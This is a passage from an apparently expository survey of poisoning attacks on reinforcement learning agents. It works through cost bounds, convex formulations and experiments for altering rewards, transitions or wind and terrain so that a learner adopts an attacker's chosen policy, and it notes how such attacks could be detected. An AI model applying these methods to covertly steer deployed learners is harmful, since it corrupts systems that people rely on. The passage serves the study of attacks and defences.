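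$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\Big(\min_{s,a}|T_{s,a}|\Big)^{1/\alpha} \ \le\ \|\mathbf{r}^*-\mathbf{r}^0\|_\alpha \ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(\varepsilon)\,T^{1/\alpha}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}^*$ is the set of poisoned rewards that requires the smallest change, and $|T_{s,a}|$ is the number of records in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. In the two-state MDP, $\Delta = 10 - 9 + 1 = 2$. The lower bound is $\tfrac12 \times 0.1 \times 2 \times 1 = 0.1$, the upper bound is $\tfrac12 \times 1.9 \times 2 \times \sqrt4 = 3.8$, and the true minimum is 2.

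The factor of one half appears because the attacker can close the gap from both sides. To prove the upper bound, Ma and colleagues raise the Q-values of all target actions by $\Delta/2$ and lower all others by $\Delta/2$. A reward equals a Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state, so if each of those values shifts by at most $\Delta/2$, the reward shifts by at most $(1+\gamma)\Delta/2$. In the two-state MDP, this construction happens to give the smallest attack. The best continuation has value 10 before and after the attack, so each reward changes by 1, below the bound of 1.9.

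The lower bound comes from the state with the largest shortfall, where either the target action's Q-value must rise by at least $\Delta/2$ or a competing action's must fall by at least that much. Reward changes accumulate over all future steps, so if no reward changes by more than $\delta$, no Q-value changes by more than $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. At least one reward must therefore change by at least $(1-\gamma)\Delta/2$, which is 0.1 in the example.

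The remaining factors are record counts. The learner averages the rewards for each state-action pair, so the attacker has to outweigh all the clean records for that pair. Ma and colleagues show that shifting the reward in every record for a pair by the same amount is always among the smallest changes that achieve this. If the two-state dataset contained each record 100 times, the Euclidean norm of the changes would rise from 2 to 20 and the sum of absolute changes from 4 to 400, while the largest single change would still be 1. The lower bound uses the number of records for the rarest pair, since the attacker might need to change only that pair's rewards.

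The bounds are far apart when the discount factor is close to 1. Ignoring the record counts, the upper bound is 19 times the lower one at a discount factor of 0.9, and 199 times at 0.99. The bounds are more useful for showing how the required reward change grows with the shortfall and the amount of data than for predicting its size.

### Checking only the neighbours of the target

Ma and colleagues compare actions state by state. An attacker can instead measure the margin by a policy's overall score, in which case the target must beat all $|A|^{|S|}-1$ other policies. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) proved in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* that if the target beats each of its neighbours by $\epsilon$, it beats every other policy by $\epsilon$. Neighbours are the policies that differ from the target in exactly one state, so the attacker needs to check only $|S||A| - |S|$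 policies. With 20 states and 5 actions, that means 80 comparisons instead of about 95 trillion.

The proof starts from an identity for the score $\rho$. Let $\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}$ be the neighbour that takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s)$ be the share of time this neighbour spends in $s$. Then

$$\rho^{\pi^{\dagger}} - \rho^{\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}} = \mu(s)\,\big(Q^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) - Q^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s,a)\big).$$

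If the target policy scores higher than all its neighbours, every difference in Q-values on the right is positive. The gap in score between the target and a policy that differs from it in several states is a weighted sum of such differences, so the target scores higher than that policy too.

The target also beats every policy that differs from it in more than one state by at least $\epsilon$. Because the target is the best policy, such a policy can always switch back to the target's action in at least one of those states without lowering its score. Repeating this until only one difference is left gives a neighbour of the target that scores at least as high as the original policy. The target beats this neighbour by at least $\epsilon$, so it beats the original policy by at least $\epsilon$ too.

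In the poisoned two-state MDP, with the agent equally likely to start in A or B, always moving scores 1. Its two neighbours, which each stay in one state and move in the other, score 0.05, and always staying scores 0. The margin between always moving and the next-best policies is 0.95. The identity gives the same number, since a neighbour that stays in A spends 95% of its discounted time there and the gap in Q-values is 1.

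A policy's score is a weighted average of rewards, with weights given by the share of time it spends in each state. An attacker who changes only rewards does not affect these weights and can compute them in advance. The conditions for installing the target policy are then linear in the rewards, and finding the smallest change is again a convex program that always has a solution. Rakhsha and colleagues first proved this for agents that maximize undiscounted average reward and later stated it for discounted rewards. Changing the transitions changes the weights, so that problem is non-convex in general.

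If the attacker may not touch the target policy's own rewards, no solver is necessary. The cheapest attack lowers the reward of each non-target action by

$$\chi(s,a) = \left[\frac{\rho^{\pi^{\dagger}\{s;a\}} - \rho^{\pi^{\dagger}} + \epsilon}{\mu(s)}\right]_+$$

with all scores taken from the original environment. In the two-state MDP, a neighbour originally scores 0.95 and the target 0. With $\epsilon = 0.95$ the formula gives $(0.95 + 0.95)/0.95 = 2$, so "stay" falls from 1 to −1. This is the one-sided attack that costs 2.83.

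Rakhsha and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on a chain of four states, where the agent can go left or right, its move succeeds with probability 0.9, and the target policy always goes right. The attack that could change any reward sometimes needed much smaller changes than the one limited to the rewards of non-target actions. Both needed larger changes as the margin grew, but neither became impossible. Solving the general program took about 0.01 seconds for four states and 0.8 seconds for 100 states.

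### A victim that controls a vehicle

Ma and colleagues' second victim works with continuous quantities, such as the position and velocity of a vehicle and the force that pushes it. The state $s$ and action $a$ are vectors, and the next state is $Fs + Ga$ plus random noise, for fixed matrices $F$ and $G$. Instead of a reward, the agent receives a loss that it wants to keep small:

$$L(s,a) = \tfrac12 s^{\top} W s + w^{\top}s + \tfrac12 a^{\top} U a + c$$

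The matrix $W$ penalizes distance from a desired state and $U$ penalizes effort. For this kind of problem, which engineers call linear-quadratic control, the best policy always has the form $a = Ks + k$. The matrix $K$ determines how strongly the agent reacts to the state, and $k$ is a constant push. They follow from the loss, with

$$K = -\gamma\,(U+\gamma G^{\top}XG)^{-1}G^{\top}XF, \qquad X = W + \gamma F^{\top}X(F+GK)$$

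where $X$ describes the loss the agent expects in the future.

Here the attacker can't install any policy that isn't linear in the state, and can't install many linear ones either. Suppose the state is a single number and the next state is $s + a$. The formula for $K$ then always gives a value between −1 and 0, so the attacker can't install $a = -1.5s$, even though that policy would bring the state steadily toward zero. It moves the state to $-0.5s$, while $a = -0.5s$ moves it to $0.5s$, which is just as close to zero, with a third of the force. No loss of this form can therefore make $a = -1.5s$ optimal.

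*Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation* (Huang and Zhu, 2022) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a policy to be optimal under some such loss, given mild assumptions about the system. The conditions concern only $K$, and once $K$ satisfies them, the attacker can obtain any constant push $k$ by adjusting $w$. Ma and colleagues avoid the question of whether a suitable loss exists by having the attacker choose its own loss and target the policy that is optimal for it.

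Fixing the target removes most of the difficulty, as it did for the tabular learner. With $K^{\dagger}$ known, the attacker can multiply out the inverse and obtain $-\gamma G^{\top}XF = (U + \gamma G^{\top}XG)K^{\dagger}$, which is linear in the unknowns $X$ and $U$. The remaining difficulty is the learner's estimate of the loss. The learner fits $W$, $U$, $w$ and $c$ to the recorded rewards by least squares, but it accepts only a $W$ that never rewards distance and a $U$ that always penalizes effort. Because of these limits, the best fit may lie on the edge of the allowed region, where the linear equations for an unconstrained fit no longer hold.

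Ma and colleagues therefore solve a stricter surrogate problem, in which the fit without limits must already satisfy the limits. They give the example of a learner that picks the number $a \ge 0$ that minimizes $(a+3)^2$. The learner picks 0, but without the limit it would pick −3, so the surrogate problem has no solution. Any attack that solves the surrogate also works on the real learner, but the surrogate may exclude an attack that changes the rewards less.

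Huang and Zhu avoid the surrogate by requiring the false losses to match some quadratic loss exactly. They argue that this makes the attack harder to detect, and their problem is convex, so they can find its true minimum. However, the requirement rules out attacks that change only a few records, since a few isolated changes will not generally fit any quadratic loss. In their test, the attacker changed the 400 recorded losses by 2.3%, measured by the Euclidean norm, and a vehicle that should have come to rest at the origin learned to stop at a dangerous position instead.

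### How small the changes were in experiments

Ma and colleagues also tested their attack on two grid mazes and a simulated vehicle. In the first maze, the agent walks to a goal worth 2, losing 1 for entering a white cell and 10 for entering a gray one. The best route avoids the gray cells, but the target route goes through two of them. In the second, the agent loses 1 per step and can reach a nearby goal worth 1 or a distant one worth 2. The nearby goal is better, but the attacker wants the agent to go to the distant one. The vehicle should come to rest at the origin, but the attacker wants it to stop at (0, 1).

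The attack succeeded in all three tasks, under both the Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute changes:

| Task | Euclidean change (size of clean rewards) | Sum of absolute changes (size of clean rewards) | Rewards changed when minimizing the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with gray cells | 2.64 (21.61) | 3.27 (105) | 1 |
| Maze with two goals | 0.38 (11.09) | 1.05 (121) | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 (112.94) | 5.44 (2,088.57) | 10 of 400 |

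Minimizing the sum leads to sparse attacks because the sum, unlike the Euclidean norm, doesn't penalize concentrating the change in a few records. In the first maze, every action at the goal originally gave a reward of 0, and the attacker changed only the reward for "go up" there, raising it to 3.27. The agent stays at the goal forever, so it can collect this reward at every step. The sooner it arrives, the less these rewards are discounted, so it takes the shorter route despite the two penalties of 10.

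The vehicle attack needed only a small change to the rewards partly because its target policy was close to the one the learner found in the clean data. The two policies have almost the same matrix $K$ and differ mainly in the constant push. In the two-state MDP, the target is the worst policy, and the attacker's change of 2 is larger than the clean rewards, which have a Euclidean norm of 1.41.

Comparing an attack's change to the rewards with the size of the clean rewards can also mislead. Adding 100 to every reward in the two-state MDP would not affect the best policy or the size of the change the attack needs, but that change would drop from 141% of the clean rewards to about 1%. Comparing it with the normal variation in the rewards would be more informative, since a defender would look for changes that stand out from that variation.

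### What the attacker must know and be able to do

Ma and colleagues' attacker knows the learner's method in detail, including which estimate of the transition probabilities the learner will pick if the data allow several equally good ones. The attack also depends on how the learner estimates rewards. Suppose there are 100 records for each state-action pair and the attacker puts the whole change for a pair into one of them. This shifts the average as intended, but a learner that used the median would ignore it.

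The dataset must also contain every state-action pair at least once, because the learner has no reward estimate for a pair it has never seen. This is realistic for a small table, but large environments rarely satisfy the condition.

The guarantee that any policy can be installed in a tabular MDP also depends on the attacker being able to set rewards to any value. In the first maze, the sparse attack used a reward of 3.27 where the highest true reward was 2, so a range check would have exposed it. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that some policies require too much change to the rewards to install when rewards are bounded and the attacker leaves the target's own rewards alone. The two-state MDP is an example if rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The smallest attack sets "move" to 1 and "stay" to 0, which is just within bounds, but an attacker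 who can't raise "move" can at best lower "stay" to 0, which leaves the two actions tied.

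## Can an attacker install a policy by changing how the environment responds?

Ma and colleagues' attacker can rewrite every reward in the learner's records, but many systems don't give outsiders that access. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Transferable Environment Poisoning* that a robot may compute its rewards from sensors sealed inside it. An attacker can more easily reach the robot's surroundings, a shop's supply of goods or a chatbot's conversation history.

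### How a worse destination lowers an action's value

Transition poisoning leaves an action's immediate reward alone and changes the other part of its Q-value, the discounted average value of the next states. If the attacker takes probability $m$ away from a next state worth $V_{\text{high}}$ and gives it to one worth $V_{\text{low}}$, the action's Q-value falls by

$$\gamma\, m\,(V_{\text{high}}-V_{\text{low}}).$$

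Suppose an action always leads to a state with value 10, the worst state has value 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the attacker makes the action lead to the worst state one time in five, its Q-value falls by $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.8$, even though the reward for taking it stays the same.

The attacker can also make the target action lead to better states. This is harder to plan because it changes the value of every state from which the agent might later take that action.

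### Changing rewards and transitions together

Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker use both channels at once. The attacker looks for the rewards $\widehat R$ and transition probabilities $\widehat P$ with the smallest cost, where $C_r$ is the price of changing rewards and $C_p$ the price of changing probabilities. The target policy must beat each of its neighbours by the margin $\epsilon$, which is enough to beat every other policy, and the new probabilities must satisfy

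$$\widehat P(s'|s,a) \ge \delta\,\overline P(s'|s,a) \quad \text{for every } s, a \text{ and } s'.$$

The number $\delta$, between 0 and 1, limits how far the attacker can lower a transition probability. With $\delta = 0.5$, the attacker can at most halve it. Any positive $\delta$ keeps every previously possible transition possible, so no policy gets permanently cut off from part of the environment.

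A small $\delta$ gives the attacker more freedom, but it can make some steps extremely rare. The learner may then need a very long time to explore the altered environment, and its average reward over a realistic period may be far from the long-run score the attacker calculated. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore advise choosing $\delta$ with the length of training in mind.

The joint problem is not convex, because the share of time that a policy spends in each state depends on the transition probabilities:

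$$\mu^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\,d_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s|s',\pi(s'))\,\mu^{\pi}(s')$$

Here $d_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. When the attacker changes transitions, $P$ and $\mu$ are both unknown and the equation multiplies them, which makes the problem non-convex. For example, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both satisfy $xy = 1$, but their midpoint (1.25, 1.25) does not. Similarly, the average of two successful attacks may fail, and a solver that improves an attack step by step can get stuck at a local optimum. If the attacker leaves the target policy's own rewards and transitions unchanged, the problem becomes convex again.

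### When transitions are the cheaper channel

Lowering a reward by 1 costs $C_r$ and lowers the action's Q-value by 1. Moving probability $m$ costs $2C_p m$, because the formula counts both the probability taken from one state and the probability added to another. Comparing the effect per unit of cost gives a simple rule. Redirecting probability from a next state $s'$ to the lowest-valued state is cheaper than cutting the reward if

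$$\gamma\, C_r\,\big(V^{\pi^{\dagger}}(s') - V^{\pi^{\dagger}}_{\min}\big) > 2\,C_p.$$

With $C_r = 3$, $C_p = 1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, changing transitions has a lower attack cost than changing the reward only if the values of the two states differ by more than about 0.74. In the example above they differ by 10, so the attack cost of lowering the Q-value by 1.8 is 0.4 if the attacker changes transitions and 5.4 if the attacker changes the reward.

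Rakhsha and colleagues turn this rule into an attack, whose cost is an upper bound on the minimum cost. They rank the states by their value under the target policy. For each non-target action, they reduce the probability of reaching the highest-valued states to the limit set by $\delta$ and shift the removed probability to the lowest-valued state. They stop when the next state fails the rule, or when reducing its probability would lower the Q-value more than necessary. If the Q-value is still too high, they lower the reward to make up the difference.

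Their lower bound applies to every successful attack:

$$\text{Cost} \ \ge\ \frac{1-\gamma+\gamma\,\delta\,\overline\alpha}{2/C_r+\gamma\,\text{sp}(V^{\pi^{\dagger}})/C_p}\ \max_{s,a}\chi_0(s,a)$$

The last factor is the largest amount by which another action's Q-value exceeds the target action's, so a target policy that starts far behind requires a larger change to install. The span $\text{sp}(V^{\pi^{\dagger}})$ is the difference in value between the most and least valuable states. A wide span lowers the bound because redirecting the agent then has a large effect. The number $\overline\alpha$ measures how much the possible next states of any two actions overlap. When they overlap a lot, the effect of a change fades quickly, so the attacker has to change more.

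The span is zero in the two-state MDP because the policy of always moving has value 0 in both states, so under the rule the constructed attack changes only rewards. With $C_r = 1$, a score margin of 0.95, and cost measured by the largest single change, the lower bound on the cost is 0.05 and the upper bound is about 3.0. The minimum cost of an attack on rewards alone is 1. The upper bound is loose partly because it allows for the worst effect that altered transitions could have on the time spent in each state, although this attack doesn't alter them.

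### Policies that transitions cannot install

An attacker who can change only transitions sometimes cannot succeed. In the two-state MDP, "stay" gives a reward of 1 in both states and "move" gives 0. An agent that always stays therefore receives 1 on every step, even if the attacker makes "stay" carry it to the other state. Since 1 is the highest reward in this MDP, always staying remains the best policy under any transition probabilities, and the attacker cannot install any of the other three.

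Transitions affect a policy's score only by changing how often the agent collects each reward. If all rewards are equal, or differ by less than the margin, no attack on transitions can succeed.

In the first of their two papers, Rakhsha and colleagues prove a condition under which such an attack does succeed, for agents that maximize average reward. For every non-target action $a$ that does not already lose to the target action by enough, it requires

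$$\sum_{s'}\overline P(s'|s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\,V(s') - V_{\min} - \delta\,\text{sp}(V) \ \ge\ \overline R(s,a)-\overline R(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) + \epsilon\,(1+D)$$

where $V$ is the value of each state under the target policy and $D$ is the longest time that policy takes, on average, to get from one state to another. The left side is roughly what the agent loses in future value if action $a$ takes it to the worst state. The right side is what it gains at once by choosing $a$, plus an allowance for the margin. When the condition holds, the attacker can treat the worst state as a sink and redirect the tempting actions there.

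### Simulations on a chain and a navigation task

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the joint attack offline on two small environments. The first is the four-state chain from their reward experiments, where rewards depend only on the state. The reward is 0.5 in two states and −0.5 in a third, and the researchers varied it from −5 to 5 in the fourth. The second is a navigation task with nine states and two actions. They varied one of its rewards in the same way, and the others range from −2.5 to 1. They set $C_r = 3$, $C_p = 1$, $\delta = 0.0001$ and a discount factor of 0.99, and measured cost by the largest change to any state-action pair.

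In both environments, the joint attack could require much smaller changes than an attack on only rewards or only transitions. It also required much smaller changes than a joint attack that left the target policy's own actions untouched. Attacks that could change rewards always succeeded, but they needed larger changes as the margin rose. In the chain, attacks on transitions alone failed once the margin exceeded 0.75. The limit was 0.85 in the earlier paper's version of the chain, for an agent that maximizes average reward.

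These results come from an approximate solver. For attacks on transitions alone, it generates many random changes that raise the target policy's score, solves the convex problem starting from each one, and keeps the solution with the lowest attack cost. For joint attacks, it starts from mixtures of the original environment and the solutions for each channel alone. The solver can miss a lower-cost attack, so the true cost of the joint attack may be even lower and the true limit on the margin somewhat higher.

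Repeating the convex problem also takes time, as the average run times on longer chains show:

| Attack | 4 states | 20 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 s | 0.04 s | 0.61 s |
| Transitions only | 3.09 s | 14.98 s | 126.97 s |
| Both, leaving the target's own actions alone | 0.06 s | 0.22 s | 1.27 s |
| Both, without that restriction | 8.35 s | 42.45 s | 273.20 s |

An offline attacker solves the problem only once, so a solving time of four and a half minutes is no obstacle. However, all the environments are small enough to list in a table.

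### Training wheels

Changing the dynamics also began as a way to help a learner. *Cultivating Desired Behaviour* (Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a child learning to ride a bicycle. Watching a parent ride helps little, and a promise of candy makes the child try harder without making the task easier. Training wheels change how the bicycle responds, and the parent can raise them gradually until the child rides without them.

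Their learner uses policy iteration, which alternates between calculating the value of its current policy and shifting toward the actions that look better. Between these rounds, the teacher may change the transition probabilities. The teacher pays a single cost that covers both the changes and the learner's deviation from the target policy:

$$\text{Cost} = \sum_{s,a} q(s,a) \sum_{s',a'} \widehat P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s')\,\log\frac{\widehat P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s')}{\overline P(s'|s,a)\,\pi^{\dagger}(a'|s')}$$

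This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence rate, which measures how far one random process departs from another over the long run. $q(s,a)$ is the share of steps on which the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$, so changes to rarely visited state-action pairs add little to the cost. The logarithm splits into a term for the altered dynamics and a term for the learner's policy. The cost is infinite if the teacher makes a transition possible that the original dynamics rule out, so the teacher can only make existing outcomes more or less likely. The teacher could therefore change nothing in the two-state MDP, where each action has only one possible outcome.

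Rabinovich and colleagues tested the method on a 4×4 grid of hilly terrain, where climbing often fails. The learner found the shortest route to the goal in four rounds by itself and in three with the teacher's help. When the teacher then tried to make it avoid the centre and walk around the edge, it adopted that route in four rounds. The altered dynamics resembled a terrain with a hole in the middle. The teaching cost was 7.17 for the detour and 2.15 for the shortest route. The average change to a transition probability was 0.058 in the first round and 0.036 in the last.

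They also built a 2×2 grid in which the learner had to reach a neighbouring corner by the long way round. Incentives that depend only on the state can't teach this. They would have to rise along the route to keep the learner from stopping, but then the incentive would be highest at the goal, and the learner would step straight there. Changing the dynamics worked, though a bonus for setting off on the long route could have worked too.

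If the target policy isn't the best one under the natural dynamics, a learner that keeps learning will abandon it once the teacher stops changing the environment. An attacker has the same problem unless the victim's training ends while the changes are still in place.

### Attacking an unfamiliar learner

Xu and colleagues adapted this method for attacks. Their attacker is a second reinforcement learner that observes the victim's policy at regular intervals, changes the terrain and is penalised in the same way. Its target policy covers only chosen states. The attacker trains on a proxy agent whose learning algorithm it knows, then applies what it has learned to the real victim. They expect this to work because the environment determines which policy is best, while the learning algorithm mainly affects how quickly an agent finds it.

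Xu and colleagues measured success as the share of target states in which the victim chose the desired action. On a hilly grid, their attack reached 95%, while two versions of Zhang and colleagues' adaptive reward poisoning reached 85% and 40%. On a grid modelled on Ma and colleagues' maze with two goals, Xu and colleagues' attack reached 94%. However, they did not control for how much each attack changed. On the grid with two goals, their attack raised the probability that one action left the victim standing still by 0.793, which would be hard to overlook.

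The attack also worked on victims whose algorithm differed from the proxy's. Xu and colleagues tested Q-learning, the closely related Sarsa, and Monte Carlo learning, which updates only after a complete episode. Every combination of proxy and victim exceeded 80% success within 3,000 steps. Q-learning was the best proxy and Monte Carlo the worst, which they attribute partly to how much each one explores. They also tested an attacker that couldn't see the victim's policy and used a neural network to infer it from the victim's movements. This attacker eventually succeeded as often but took longer. Xu and colleagues call their test environments "quite simplistic", and the attacker still had to know exactly how the terrain affected movement.

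Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, removed that requirement. Their attacker can adjust a few physical settings, such as elevation or wind, without a model of what they do. It observes the victim's states and actions, and a neural network compresses them into a short list of numbers, $z$. The network learns to do this by predicting the victim's next action and the environment's next state. The attacker then minimizes

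$$c = (1-\omega)\left(1 - \frac{z\cdot z^{*}}{\|z\|\,\|z^{*}\|}\right) + \omega\,\frac{\|e-e_0\|_2}{\|e_{\text{limit}}-e_0\|_2}$$

The first term measures how much the victim's behaviour differs from the desired behaviour, which the network summarizes as $z^{*}$. The second compares the change in settings from $e_0$ to $e$ with the largest change allowed. On the hilly grid, the attack did about as well as the 2021 version. Raising $\omega$ from 0 to 0.5 reduced the change in elevation needed for complete success from 21.6 to 16.1 in Euclidean norm. But the attacker needed about 800 practice episodes at $\omega = 0.5$, compared with 300 at $\omega = 0.1$.

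Their harder test was LunarLander, a simulated spaceship that should land between two flags. The attacker could change the wind once every 80 episodes and wanted the ship to hover near the right flag for at least 1,000 steps. Victims trained with the deep learning algorithm DQN matched the desired behaviour by more than 90% within two changes of wind, and those trained with PPO, another deep learning algorithm, did so within three. A simpler algorithm, VPG, needed ten. Both the DQN and the PPO agent still hovered when Xu and colleagues put them back in the natural environment.

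The similarity score comes from the network that the attacker trained, so it isn't an independent measure of success. Xu and colleagues also plotted 500 of the victim's flights against 500 desired ones and found that the two sets overlapped, but the plot relies on the same network. The attack also requires more access to the environment than "black-box" suggests. The attacker restarts both the proxy and the environment for every practice episode, so it needs a copy of the environment or a simulator. Training the attacker for the hilly grid took about 23 hours on one graphics processor.

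Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, also consider an attacker who has no model of the environment and interferes while the agent learns. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concerns attacks that work through the behaviour of another agent. Each agent is part of the other's environment, so an attacker who controls one can change the results of the other's actions without changing the physical surroundings.

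## How can an attacker steer an agent that is still learning?

An online attacker must change each reward and next state as the agent receives it, because there is no dataset to edit. Rakhsha and colleagues adapt the offline solution to this case. The attacker computes a poisoned environment in which the target policy is best by a margin $\epsilon$, then draws every reward and next state from that environment instead of the real one. The poisoned environment stays the same throughout training, so the agent learns the target policy through its ordinary learning process. An attacker who can read the agent's Q-table might do better by adjusting the rewards as the agent learns.

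### From regret to mismatch

The attacker wants the average mismatch, the fraction of training steps on which the agent deviates from the target policy, to approach zero. It also wants a low average cost, which is the weighted change to the rewards and transitions the agent encounters, averaged over training steps.

For agents that maximize undiscounted average reward, Rakhsha and colleagues bound the mismatch by the agent's regret in the poisoned environment:

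$$\mathbb E[\text{AvgMiss}(T)] \le \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon\,T}\Big(\mathbb E[\text{Regret}(T)] + 2\,\|V^{\pi^{\dagger}}\|_\infty\Big)$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest share of time that any neighbour of the target policy spends in the state where the two differ. Because of the margin, every non-target action has a Q-value at least $\epsilon/\mu_{\max}$ below the target action's. Each departure from the target therefore adds at least that much to the regret, apart from a correction for the states where training starts and ends, so an agent with little regret can't have departed often.

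In the two-state MDP, suppose the reward for "move" is still 0 but the attacker has lowered the reward for "stay" from 1 to −1. Always moving gives a total reward of 0 and each "stay" loses 1, so the agent's regret equals the number of times it stays.

UCRL, an algorithm that acts on the most favourable model consistent with its data, has a known regret bound. With probability $1-\delta$, its regret is at most

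$$34\,D\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T\log(T/\delta)},$$

where $D$ is roughly the number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. For the two-state MDP, $D$ is 1, and at 95% confidence the bound allows about 394,000 stays in the first million steps. After 100 million steps, it allows 4.5% of them. The guarantee takes hold slowly, even in a tiny environment.

With discounting, Rakhsha and colleagues instead count suboptimal steps, in which the agent takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. If the target policy is best by a margin of $\epsilon$, it is the only policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, so the average mismatch is the number of suboptimal steps divided by $T$.

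### Why the cheapest offline attack is expensive online

The smallest offline attack on the two-state MDP raises the reward for "move" from 0 to 1 and lowers the reward for "stay" from 1 to 0. If the attacker uses the same attack online, it has to change the reward by 1 on every step, even after the agent has adopted the target policy.

The non-target-only attack cuts the reward for "stay" to −1 and leaves "move" alone. It costs 2 per stay and nothing per move, so it has the lower cost per step once the agent stays less than half the time. The average cost of any non-target-only attack is at most the largest change to any state-action pair multiplied by the bound on the average mismatch. If the agent is a no-regret learner, the average cost and the average mismatch therefore both shrink to zero.

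The restriction also makes the joint problem of changing rewards and transitions convex. The target policy's values, its score $\rho$ and its travel times between states stay the same, so the attacker can compute them beforehand.

One nonlinear quantity remains, the share of time $\mu(s)$ that a neighbour spends in the state $s$ where it takes another action $a$. Without discounting, the neighbour takes $a$ whenever it is in $s$ and then follows the target policy until it returns. If a round trip takes five steps on average, the neighbour spends one fifth of its time in $s$. Writing $\tau(s',s)$ for the target policy's average travel time from $s'$ to $s$ gives

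$$\frac{1}{\mu(s)} = 1+\sum_{s'}\widehat P(s'|s,a)\,\tau(s',s),$$

which is linear in the transition probabilities. The condition that the target beat this neighbour by $\epsilon$ becomes

$$V(s)-\widehat R(s,a)+\rho-\sum_{s'}\widehat P(s'|s,a)\big[V(s')+\epsilon\,\tau(s',s)\big]\ \ge\ \epsilon,$$

where $V$ counts rewards relative to the target policy's average. The term in brackets shows where the attacker should redirect the agent. A low-valued state is a good destination, but one from which the agent takes long to return is less useful, because the neighbour then makes its mistake less often and loses less per step.

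Each condition involves the rewards and transitions of only one state-action pair, so the problem splits into $|S|(|A|-1)$ separate convex problems. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 80 small problems. A similar formula covers discounted rewards.

### Simulations with UCRL and Q-learning

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the online attacks on the four-state chain and the nine-state navigation task from their offline experiments, with a margin of 0.1. They attacked UCRL for average reward and Q-learning for discounted reward. In both environments, the non-target-only attack made the learners follow the target policy with little total change. Without that restriction, the joint attack's total change grew in proportion to time, although it needs smaller changes offline.

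Against UCRL, the average mismatch and cost kept falling. Against Q-learning they fell and then levelled off, because this learner took a random action with a fixed probability of 0.001 however long it had trained. If its estimates become accurate enough after $N$ steps, the expected number of mismatches is at most about

$$N + 0.001\,(T-N),$$

so the average can settle at up to 0.1% instead of zero. With two actions, half of the random choices happen to be the target action. In the two-state MDP the attacker would then pay about 0.001 per step indefinitely, or 1,000 per million steps.

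These attacks still assume that the attacker knows the environment.

### Learning the environment from the victims

A seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to promote a product on an online marketplace rarely knows how the market behaves or which ranking algorithm the platform uses. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents U2, an attack for such cases. In its setting, $L$ learners enter the same environment one after another, each for $T$ steps, as when many virtual assistants learn the same task. The attacker sees every state, action and true reward, and can change the reward the learner receives. It knows in advance the states and actions, the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and a bound on the reward noise, but not the reward function, the transition probabilities or the learners' algorithms.

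U2 uses the first learners to explore. The attacker replaces every reward with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, which makes all policies equally good. A competent learner then has to try every state-action pair. If it neglected one, it couldn't distinguish this environment from those where that pair's average reward is slightly higher or slightly lower, and it would choose wrongly in one of them. The proof assumes each learner finds a nearly best policy with a failure probability below $1/(8|S||A|)$, which is 1 in 32 for the two-state MDP.

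From these observations, the attacker builds a set of environments that could plausibly be the real one. It then lowers the reward of each non-target action by

$$\widehat\Delta(s,a) = \Big[Q_{\text{high}}(s,a)-V_{\text{low}}(s)+\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\text{low}}(s)}\Big]_+$$

where "high" and "low" mark the largest and smallest values in that set. Such a penalty installs the target policy in every plausible environment, so it also works in the real one. Exploration ends when the penalty is certain to exceed the best white-box penalty by at most a chosen amount $m$.

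The attack's cost includes the changes to the rewards and a charge $\lambda$ for each step off the target policy, averaged over all learners and steps. It has two parts with high probability. The first comes from exploration and shrinks as more learners arrive, because the number of learners the attacker uses to explore grows only as $\log L$. The second is at most

$$\big(\|\Delta^{*}\|_\infty+\lambda+m\big)\,\frac{\text{SubOpt}(T)}{T},$$

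where $\Delta^{*}$ is the best white-box penalty and $\text{SubOpt}(T)$ bounds the number of suboptimal steps per learner. The white-box attack has the same bound without $m$.

U2's main weakness is the number of observations it needs. Suppose the two-state MDP had 1,000 learners, and the attacker allowed for reward noise with a standard deviation of 1 and wanted 95% confidence with $m = 1$. The stopping rule would then continue exploration until the learners had tried every state-action pair more than 14 million times. U2 also needs a large population, because an attacker with only one victim would have no learners left to attack after exploring.

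Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, attack a single learner instead. They avoid U2's long exploration by never estimating the transitions. The attacker estimates only the average rewards, from the true rewards it sees as the learner trains, and punishes non-target actions heavily enough to cover every possible consequence. In an episode of $H$ steps, it reports for a non-target action at step $h$ a reward of

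$$R_{\text{low}}(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) - \varepsilon - (H-h)\,\big(R_{\max}-R_{\min}\big),$$

where $R_{\text{low}}$ is a cautious estimate of the target action's reward, and $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest plausible average rewards. Even if the non-target action led to the best possible future and the target action to the worst, the target action would still look better.

For a learner whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, the attacker's total change to the rewards also grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. But the individual changes are easy to notice. In the two-state MDP with ten-step episodes and no discounting, the attacker would report a reward of about −9 for choosing to stay at the first step, although any reward below 0 would be enough.

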